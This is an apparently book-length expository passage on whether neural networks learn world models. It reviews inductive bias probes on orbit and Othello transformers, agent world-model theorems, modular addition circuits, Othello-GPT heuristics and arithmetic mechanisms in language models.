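Vafa and colleagues' test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines a network's answers rather than its activations. One of their cases resembles the token on five squares. A network learns to continue lists of moves (left, right or stay) along a row of five squares, where a move into a wall is illegal. The researchers then toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1, take 100 lists of moves, and give each list the label of the square where it ends. They fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and have it label lists it hasn't seen. They do this 100 times in all, each time with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the original network.

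Let $m_D(x)$ be the label that a copy fine-tuned on data $D$ gives to list $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the square where $x$ ends. The researchers calculate one score for respecting states and another for distinguishing them:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

Coin tosses give two different squares the same label half the time, so even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of about 0.5. The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network has to do well on both scores, as with the compression and distinction tests, because random guessing alone gives a D-IB of 1.

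On the row of five squares, every trained network's most probable next move was always legal. But the transformer scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. If an R-IB of 0 means agreeing half the time, its copies gave the same label to two lists ending on the same square about 74 percent of the time. That is poor, because there are only five labels to learn and the 100 examples include an average of about 20 per square. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB.

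### Orbits without gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star with between half and five times the sun's mass and up to ten planets, which didn't pull on one another. The transformer predicted held-out orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

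The state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 values of a different linear function of the state. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

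They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. Given 1 percent of the true force vectors along the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including

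$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

For the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

The five "galaxies" were five random samples of 1,000 predictions from the same fine-tuned network, although people often retell the result as a network that uses a different law of gravity in each galaxy. If those predictions had followed a simple wrong law, the search should have found it repeatedly. It found five unrelated formulas instead, which suggests that the predictions followed no simple law. If $m_1$ is the planet's mass, which was at most a thousandth of the sun's, then $\cos(2.19\,m_1)$ is 1 to five decimal places, and the first formula is effectively a constant. The formulas are fitted curves that describe the network's output badly, so we shouldn't treat them as what the network computes.

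The force task also depended on the planet's mass, which can't be inferred from its orbit in these simulations because a pebble in Jupiter's place would follow the same path. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, and a physicist could use either one to work out the missing constant for that system. But the network had to store a separate constant for each of a thousand systems, while the oracle received the masses directly.

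Two further results show that this isn't the whole explanation. In the solar-system experiment, the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. The network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do depend on both masses. The search then returned $F \propto m_1/e^r$, which is wrong, although it rises with one mass and falls with distance.

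### Similar boards, similar labels

Vafa and colleagues ran the coin-toss test on a transformer trained on Othello games and on an untrained one. They also fine-tuned both on three questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs.

| Transformer on Othello | Untrained | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| D-IB | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
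| Which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Judging by the first two rows, learning Othello made the transformer a worse starting point for new tasks about the board, but the other three rows show that this training made it a much better one.

The conflict probably arises because coin tosses set the labels, so two boards that differ by a single disc get unrelated labels. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give such boards the same label unless the examples show otherwise, and this counts against it on D-IB. The same tendency helps when the task is to say which colour has more discs, because one disc rarely changes the answer. This objection doesn't apply to the row of squares, where the examples cover every state.

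Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better bias scores also did better on the three questions. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and give only the absolute values of its correlations with performance, which range from 0.46 to 0.97. But the correlations with accuracy, calculated from the scores in the paper, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher bias scores did worse. Much of this negative correlation is due to one untrained network, which guessed almost at random and so had a D-IB of 0.99, but the correlations stay negative without it. The scores therefore don't predict how useful a network for Othello will be for new tasks about the board.

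The researchers also suggest that the networks favour groups of states that allow the same next moves, rather than the true state. When they fine-tuned a network to write out the Othello board, it often got the board wrong but produced one with the right legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. The gap was smaller on the row of squares, where the values were 0.63 and 0.71.

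The grouping is real, but similarity between states could also produce it. Squares 2, 3 and 4 allow the same moves, but they are also close together, 1.3 squares apart on average, compared with 2.3 for pairs that allow different moves. The network also can't have merged these squares completely. Moving left twice is legal from square 3 but not from square 2, so a network that always makes legal moves must distinguish them.

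### Absent or out of reach

A network can contain a structure that a probe reads easily but that new learning makes little use of. Suppose one activation is $u$, which is unrelated to the state $s$, and another is $0.1s$. Both $u$ and $s$ are always 1 or −1. In a small data set the correct label is $s$, but $u$ happens to equal $s$ in every example. The smallest weights that fit the labels are about 0.99 for the first activation and 0.099 for the second, so 99 percent of each prediction comes from $u$. On new inputs where $u$ and $s$ differ, the prediction follows $u$ and is always wrong. A probe fitted to examples where the two sometimes differ would still read $s$ perfectly.

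Failed fine-tuning therefore shows that the network doesn't use a structure by default, which can happen even if the network has that structure. For example, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at 10 of them. They then asked for the force at the other times, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law of gravitation when asked, so they had the law but didn't apply it to this problem.

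The results also depend on the choice of data. With 500 coin-toss examples instead of 100, the Othello transformer's D-IB rose from 0.62 to 0.85 and its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58. Training for five times as many steps changed little, so the results weren't simply due to too little training.

The researchers reply that people use these networks as starting points for new tasks. An engineer who wants to predict forces gains nothing from a representation of force that fine-tuning can't use. That is a fair reason to care about the result, but it concerns the network's usefulness more than its contents. We can't conclude much from successful fine-tuning alone either, because the network may have learned the structure during fine-tuning. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one helps. Both Othello transformers were fine-tuned on the same examples of disc counts, so the trained one's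 extra 20 points of accuracy must come from what it had already learned from games.

### Ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the orbit network's failure, starting with its input. The 2025 network's input divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The vectors for these tokens started out random, so those for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. After training, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its vector with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from the probe's readings appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

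In smaller experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. Doubling the bins therefore makes the shortfall about 2.5 times larger, unless the data grow by a factor of about 2.2.

Liu and colleagues call a poor map a deal-breaker, because a network that can't recover distances can't calculate gravity. That seems too strong. They measured the map only in the vectors that enter the first layer, and the later layers evidently combined those vectors well enough to predict the next position almost perfectly. The bins probably made distance harder to represent simply, which would make it harder to learn a simple law that depends on distance.

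They then replaced the bins with ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from its own errors, and it then predicted better than the networks with bins. But a probe still couldn't read forces from it accurately.

That changed when they shortened the context, the number of past positions the network can see. They fitted linear probes for the force on the planet and for the shape of its orbit, which they described by the lengths of the ellipse's two axes and a vector pointing along the longer one. These are the approximate $R^2$ scores:

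| Positions in view | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network, which fits ellipses, made smaller errors over long stretches, and they attribute this to its fit being less sensitive to noise. An engineer who compared the two by error on held-out orbits would therefore choose the Keplerian network.

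The Keplerian network is a good model of this world because it has a good description of the state. With the sun's mass fixed, an ellipse and the planet's place and direction on it determine all the planet's future positions. The difference would show only if something other than the sun's steady pull changed the planet's motion.

### How easily could a probe find force?

The evidence for a Newtonian network consists entirely of linear probes, and a probe may be able to calculate force from successive positions, much as it can calculate a pendulum's speed from successive angles. If $r_t$ is a planet's position at step $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, its acceleration is roughly

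$$a_t \approx \frac{r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

Acceleration is force divided by mass, and Liu's team used the same constants for every planet. The network receives $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ and must predict $r_{t+1}$. If all three are available in its activations near the output, a probe can get the acceleration by computing a multiple of $r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1}$. This would work for any accurate predictor, including one that had memorised where planets go next.

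For a circular orbit of radius 1 in their units and a time step of 0.2, the formula gives 0.997 when the true acceleration is 1. But it fails when a planet moves far in one step. At the closest point of the smallest and most elongated orbit in their data, it gives 19 when the true value is 100. A probe that scored 0.999 over all their orbits probably used more than this formula.

The force could also be read from the planet's current position alone, because the sun's pull had the same strength in every training orbit. A layer with many nonlinear units computes many different functions of that position, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth curve. Liu and colleagues report the best score from any layer and don't compare it with an untrained network or with the raw input. Still, these shortcuts don't explain why force was harder to read from the network with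 100 positions, which also receives the latest two. Shortening the context clearly changed which quantities are easiest to read from the network, but no one has shown that the network uses force to make its predictions.

Editing the represented acceleration would test this directly. Raising it by 1 should shift the next predicted position by $(\Delta t)^2$, or 0.04, in the same direction. The paper includes no such edits and doesn't repeat the fine-tuning test that the 2025 network failed.

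The researchers speculate that a network with the mechanism could handle situations unlike its training data. They didn't test this either, and the most obvious tests could mislead. If a collision knocked the planet onto a new orbit, the network that takes two positions as input would soon recover, but partly because its input would no longer include the old orbit. If the sun's mass doubled, the same network would probably fail, because the mass never varied in training and can't be worked out from two positions.

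For the same reason, shortening the context to two positions couldn't have fixed the original network. Its stars had different masses, so it needed several earlier positions to work out how strongly each star pulls. In half of its training systems, the positions were also six months apart. A planet at 0.3 astronomical units from a star like ours completes about three orbits in that time, so continuing an ellipse is a much more sensible method than adding up forces step by step.

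### What a general agent has to encode

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned the causes at work there. The proof assumes that the agent knows what the changes are.

Suppose a sailor with a barometer must decide whether to put to sea. The loss is 1 for staying in harbour and 4 for meeting a storm at sea, so the sailor should go whenever the chance of a storm is below a quarter. If the sailor learns that somebody has pushed the needle down by hand, and rightly ignores the reading, we can infer from that choice that the needle doesn't cause storms.

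The sailor's choices also reveal probabilities. Suppose the needle is stuck, and a machine will cause a storm with probability $q$ and otherwise leave the weather alone. If storms normally have probability $p$, the total chance of a storm is $q + (1-q)p$. A sailor who stays in harbour as soon as $q$ passes 1/6 is behaving as if this total reaches 1/4 at that point, which makes $p$ equal to 0.1. Richens and Everitt use changes of decision like this to recover the whole network of causes that affect the outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong. The theorem covers decisions that don't themselves affect the environment, and it excludes a few finely tuned cases.

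*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents whose actions do change the world, and with new goals instead of changes to the environment. Suppose the row of squares is slippery, so a move right from square 3 works with a probability of 0.7. With its first action, the agent chooses one of two goals for its next 20 attempts at this move, either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. It can't influence the count, so it should pick whichever is more likely. For $k = 13$, the chance of at most $k$ successes is 39 percent, so a good agent picks "more". For $k = 14$, the chance is 58 percent, so it picks "at most". We can infer the probability of 0.7 from the switch at 14 out of 20.

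In general, let $P$ be the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Suppose the agent can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is never less than $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. Someone who sees only its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.7$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.07. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no information about these probabilities if it only pursues goals it can reach in a single step. In a simulated world with 20 states, they recovered the probabilities quite accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

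"Encode" means something weaker here than in the Othello experiments. The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine the transition probabilities, so anyone with access to the choices can calculate them. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't show that the agent uses a model of those probabilities, for instance to plan. The theorem would also apply to a lookup table of the best action for every goal and situation. Whoever compiled the table needed the information, but the table can work without an internal world model.

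*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows how odd this sense can be. It extends the theorem to agents that act at random or can't fully observe their surroundings. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The best policy for the goals in the proof is to make one informed choice at the start and then wander at random, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, the agent no longer needs a model of the hidden world. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) assumes that the agent's world can be restarted, and so recovers something closer to such a model, which predicts how the agent's observations change.

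Adapting to a new goal also requires different knowledge from adapting to a change in the world. Someone who knows how often a falling barometer needle and an approaching storm follow each action can plan for any goal involving them, without knowing which causes which. But if the needle has been tampered with, they need to know that it doesn't cause the storm. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. The orbit network was tested only on a new question about the same world, so even correct force predictions wouldn't have shown that it could adapt to a heavier sun.

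The theorems don't work in reverse, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have a good model and still fail by planning badly. Success at a single task doesn't meet the theorems' conditions either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three designs of agent with built-in simulators on simple problems, including swinging up a pendulum, and compared each simulator's predictions with what happened. Some agents trained on images solved the task even though their simulators' predictions were almost useless after 30 steps. When the researchers made one such agent plan with its simulator alone, it did much worse on the pendulum.

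In a separate demonstration, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner a perfect reading of the current state and added errors only to its predicted transitions. Probes for the state still scored perfectly, but the planner performed worse.

### When sharing pays

Another theorem suggests why training on orbits alone might produce ellipses. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) treat the world as a set of hidden variables $z$, each 1 or −1. The network's input $x$ is a scrambled version of $z$ that still contains all the information. They measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables it multiplies together, and assume that the learner minimises the total degree of everything it computes.

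Suppose there are three hidden variables, each equal to 1 or −1, and the input is $x_1 = z_1$, $x_2 = z_1z_2$ and $x_3 = z_1z_2z_3$. Since each variable squared is 1, a network can recover them as $z_1 = x_1$, $z_2 = x_1x_2$ and $z_3 = x_2x_3$, with a total complexity of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Now let each task be a different weighted sum of $z_2$ and $z_3$. Solving a task directly from the input has complexity 2, while solving it from the hidden variables has complexity 1, plus the 5 that all the tasks share. For one task, the total is 2 directly and 6 through the hidden variables. For six tasks, it is 12 directly and 11 through the hidden variables, so the learner does better by recovering them.

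Zhang and colleagues prove that training on a single task never favours computing the hidden variables as an intermediate step, but that training on many tasks can, depending on which tasks are likely. If every possible function of the hidden variables is equally likely to be a task, no representation is better than any other on average. If tasks that are simple in terms of the hidden variables are more likely, the simplest solution recovers those variables exactly, apart from their order and signs. The proof also requires that some tasks consist of outputting a single hidden variable, and that the network's architecture makes the same simple functions easy to represent.

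Real networks don't minimise degree exactly, so the theorem suggests what might help but doesn't predict how any particular network will behave. In two small experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on objects moving in parabolas and on collisions. The error on unfamiliar speeds and sizes fell when they replaced half of the usual nonlinear units with units that either square a number or pass it through unchanged. Squares appear in the equations for such motion, so this result fits the condition about architecture.

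They regard next-token prediction as many tasks at once, which is plausible for ordinary text, but in a list of planetary positions every prediction is of the next point on the same curve. Computing force saves the network little work there, and Liu's team found that a network with a long context does better without it. Adding orbits disturbed by a passing star, or questions about how fast a stone falls on each planet, would give the network tasks that are easier to do by computing force.

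## Does a network that relies on many partial rules have a world model?

A network that predicted orbits by computing forces would apply one short law to every planet. When researchers examine how trained networks work, they sometimes find a procedure nearly that simple, but often they find hundreds of small rules that each cover a few cases. Finding many small rules seems to be evidence against a world model, but how strong that evidence is depends partly on how different the two kinds of mechanism are.

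### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. For example, if the days of the week are numbered 0 to 6, four days after day 5 is day 2, because 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with 113 in place of 7. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, and the model eventually got nearly all the others right.

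They worked out that the network turns addition into rotation. It gives each number $a$ an angle $wa$ on a circle and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it uses

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and a similar formula for the sine. In the seven-day week, $w$ is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 then has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and the number 4 has −0.90 and −0.43. The formula gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the sine comes to 0.97, which is the point on the circle for 2.

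The network scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is right. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well, so the network adds up scores from several circles with different step lengths. For 5 + 4 in the week, circles with steps of $w$, $2w$ and $3w$ give these scores:

| Candidate answer | Step $w$ | Step $2w$ | Step $3w$ | Total |
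|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each circle has its own pair of close rivals, and the other circles rule them out. The network for 113 used five circles.

This account has unusually good evidence. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and when Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with that sum, the loss on unseen addition problems fell. Deleting any of the five circles from the output raised the loss sharply, while deleting everything else lowered it. They also found formulas for 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged. So the account predicts what happens when someone changes the network's parts, as a mechanistic model should.

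### A table and an algorithm at once

This network had memorised its training sums by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until about epoch 10,000. Researchers call such a late jump in performance grokking.

To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five circles from the network's output at different stages of training and measured the loss on the training sums. Early on, this made little difference. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, it increased the loss more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the circles even for sums it had memorised. Then weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

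Around epoch 9,000, therefore, the network contained both a memorised table and a nearly finished algorithm, but anyone who tested it on new sums would have concluded that it had only the table.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in a network's design could lead to a different procedure. They called the rotation method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 11 and 1 lies on the line from the centre to 12, and so does the midpoint of 10 and 2. Both pairs add up to 12, so the direction of the line gives the answer.

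The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 are all at the centre, although the three sums differ. The network needs other circles to get these sums right. A Pizza network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that mastered the task passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles, and the share among deeper networks was 6 to 12 percent. The neat algorithm is a good account of the network that Nanda's team studied, but not every network learns it.

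Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed even the difference between Clock and Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong's team had published and looked at all the neurons for one circle together. They found the same disc-shaped pattern, which the Pizza account predicts, in both networks' first layer of neurons, and concluded that a true Clock doesn't arise in practice. But Zhong and colleagues had compared the networks' output scores, which depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers in the Pizza network and much less in the Clock network. The two networks can therefore share an early step and still differ in later ones.

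McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks at a coarser level, using the Chinese remainder theorem as a template. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only one number fits both. In the networks, the neurons for each circle raise the scores of a band of answers, and the answer that lies in every band gets the highest total.

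The standard example of a neat algorithm also works by combining partial answers. Twenty rules, 7 for the first remainder and 13 for the second, can identify any of 91 numbers, including numbers whose pair of remainders never came up in training. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a forum post, suggests more broadly that networks generalise by combining simple, local rules in new ways.

### How Othello-GPT guesses who owns a disc

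The earlier probes and edits showed that Othello-GPT's moves depend on an internal representation of the board, but not how the network computes that representation from a list of moves or uses it to find legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024) studied both steps and found many rules that each deal with a small part of the board.

One of these rules applies when a player moves at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards being owned by that player. This is reasonable because a disc at A4 often traps the discs beside it. But if the new disc trapped a line in another direction instead, the rule shifts the representation towards the wrong owner, and other rules have to correct it in later layers.

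For the second step, the researchers looked for neurons that detect patterns of discs that make a move legal. For instance, a player may move to G1 if F1 holds an opposing disc and E1 holds one of the player's own. The researchers counted 1,036 such patterns. They treated each neuron as a detector that is either on or off and compared it with the patterns present in 60,000 positions. Neurons in three of the later layers detected 75.2 percent of the patterns almost perfectly, and 90.6 percent by a looser standard. The true coverage is probably higher, because the total includes 76 patterns for moves to the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start. Without those, the shares are about 81 and 98 percent.

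Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percent on average and barely affected other moves. Switching one off in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15 percent. The researchers suspect that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since the network learned from random games in which every legal move was equally likely.

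These results show that the rules exist and have some effect, but not that together they account for the network's play. Showing that would require rebuilding the network from the rules, which the researchers left for later. They also couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) automates part of the search. It fits small decision trees, with up to four successive tests of the board, to predict when a neuron is active. The trees get the true board as input, so a good tree describes what a neuron responds to but doesn't explain how the network computes the board.

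### 226 − 68

Ordinary language models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, including Llama 3, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped in activations from other prompts to find the components that matter. By their measure, these components accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. In the layers that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5 percent, were enough.

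Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in a certain interval. Together, such rules can produce an answer that none of them could produce alone. For example, if one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 165, and a third favours numbers that end in 8, only 158 satisfies all three.

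The researchers wrote down several types of rule and assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the prompts the rule covers. This accounted for 91 percent of the important neurons, but a longer list of types would always account for more, so the ablations are better evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and reduced accuracy less on other prompts. In one model, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules matched the prompt, brought accuracy close to zero.

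Slightly more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, though one might expect fewer. But the rules that applied to the sums it got wrong gave the correct answer less support in total.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, but reached a very different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, the middle layers seem to combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a + b$, and later layers read the answer from it. If so, GPT-J also uses the Clock, even though it was trained on ordinary text.

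To test this, they corrupted the first number in a sum and then restored its representation in different ways. Restoring the full activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Using the helix instead, with only nine adjustable components, raised it by 7.21, and using a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

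The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10 in $a + b$ responds to sums with particular last digits, so one team could call it part of a helix and the other a rule about remainders. The accounts should differ on ranges. A neuron that follows only a wave with period 100 and peaks at 165 should also respond to results near 65 and 265, while a neuron that follows a rule for the range 150 to 180 should not. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues describe seems to follow a range rule, which a pure helix wouldn't explain.

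### Why a patchwork might be only a good fit

A sceptic can accept all these findings and say they are exactly what "good fit" means. Training keeps any rule that improves prediction on average, even if the rule is wrong in some of the cases it covers. Nothing ensures that the rules will still correct one another's mistakes in a new kind of situation. A large enough collection of rules could match almost any data, as a Copernican model with enough circles could, so its success would be little evidence of what produced the data. Othello-GPT also still makes an occasional illegal move, which a short program for the rules of Othello would never do.

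A commenter on the Othello post objected that almost any algorithm looks like a bag of rules when it runs in parallel. An ordinary program checks for legal moves by looping over the squares and directions. If a machine ran all those checks at once, an observer would see hundreds of separate tests and no loop. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. In Othello, a single sentence about a line of opposing discs with one of your own at the end generates all 1,036 patterns for legal moves.

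Other commenters pointed out that the network has too few layers to update its board one move at a time. Rough guesses that later layers correct may be close to the best this design allows. This explains why the network uses heuristics, but it doesn't make them reliable.

A more important reply is that, in Othello-GPT, the rules' estimates of who owns each square feed into a shared board, and the pattern neurons respond to that board. If the A4 rule misfires and nothing corrects it, the network has the wrong owner for B4, and every move that depends on B4 may go wrong at once. The earlier edits worked even for boards that no game could reach, so the network can use the board as a whole even though it fills in the squares piece by piece.

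It's less clear that the arithmetic rules share anything like this. Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found directly raise the scores of particular answers. If all of them did, no state in the model would correspond to the sum before the model produced its answer. The helix for $a + b$ would be such a state, at least for addition, so it is the more important finding for judging whether GPT-J has a model of numbers.

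Beckmann and Queloz think one language model can use memorised phrases, shallow rules and compact circuits side by side. They therefore recommend asking which mechanism does a particular job, rather than which one the model has as a whole. For example, the network that Nanda's team studied had both a table and an algorithm for thousands of epochs. Such a mixture makes a model harder to trust, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

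### Cartwright's banknote

Cartwright defends patchworks in science itself. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*, she borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote swept by the wind through St Stephen's Square in Vienna. Newton's mechanics predicts the fall of a stone very well, but nobody has a mechanical model of the banknote's path. A fundamentalist assumes a good enough model must exist. Cartwright replies that our evidence for the laws comes from situations our models fit, so the laws may hold in some parts of the world but not others.

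If she is right, we can't require a network's knowledge to follow from a single set of principles, because physics wouldn't meet that requirement either. There may be no unified theory for a network to learn from text about cooking, contract law and the tides.

The comparison with mechanics supports the network less than it first appears. Mechanics is dependable for falling stones, and a physicist can say in advance that a banknote in the wind is a different case, but the A4 rule goes wrong in the very situation that triggers it. Othello also has one rule that covers every square, so a patchwork of rules in the network reflects the network and its training rather than the game.

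### Short, unified or widely correct?

Compactness is attractive as a requirement because short rules tend to generalise, but whether a network looks compact depends on how one describes it. Networks can also learn modular *multiplication*, and earlier researchers found a solution that seemed much messier, with every possible frequency in use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent mess came from the method of analysis. In the seven-day week, the successive powers of 3, starting from the zeroth, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, one can multiply them by adding the exponents. The fifth power leaves 5, which is correct because 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. If one arranges the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the network's solution becomes sparse and turns out to be addition on a circle. So when a researcher finds no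 short description of a network, one may still exist.

A short description of the network can also be false. The counter on five squares, for example, would be a false description of the table that gives the same answers. So compactness isn't part of what makes something a world model, though it is some evidence that a mechanism will work on new cases.

Reliance on many partial rules matters more for the stronger claim that a network represents the rules of its world. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says a network trained on game moves can learn "a hidden internal model of the game rules and board state". The evidence from Othello-GPT supports the claim about board state much better than the claim about rules. If a new version of the game ignored diagonal lines, a programmer could update an ordinary Othello program by changing one line of code, but updating Othello-GPT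 would require finding and disabling the neurons for about a third of the patterns. No one has found a part of the network that corresponds to the rule behind all the patterns.

Unity in the form of a shared state seems closer to what the term "world model" should require. If several rules contribute to one representation of the board, and the network uses that representation for many different moves, it makes sense to say that the network has a model of the board, regardless of the number of rules. Without a shared state, the rules may still predict very well, but calling them a world model adds no information beyond the list of rules.

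The range of cases a network gets right can't settle whether it has a world model, because the perfect tic-tac-toe table is correct everywhere in the game without having one. But that range does set the scope of the claim. In GPT-J, the helix was a better substitute for the activations than a general-purpose summary of the same size when the model added or subtracted, but a worse one when it multiplied by 1.5, divided by 5 and rounded down, or solved a simple equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the helix for addition and may use other structures for other tasks. If so, the claim that GPT-J represents numbers on a helix should specify the tasks it covers.

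## What is the evidence in language models trained on ordinary text?

Anyone can check a claim about Othello-GPT's board by replaying the moves. Ordinary text allows no such check, because people disagree about what a story implies and no program lists everything that is true in a novel. Training also favors tracking state more strongly in Othello-GPT, which needs the board to predict every move, than in a language model trained on the web, which rarely needs the contents of a particular beaker. The results from small networks show that next-token prediction can produce a world model, but not that it does so when the training text covers all kinds of subjects.

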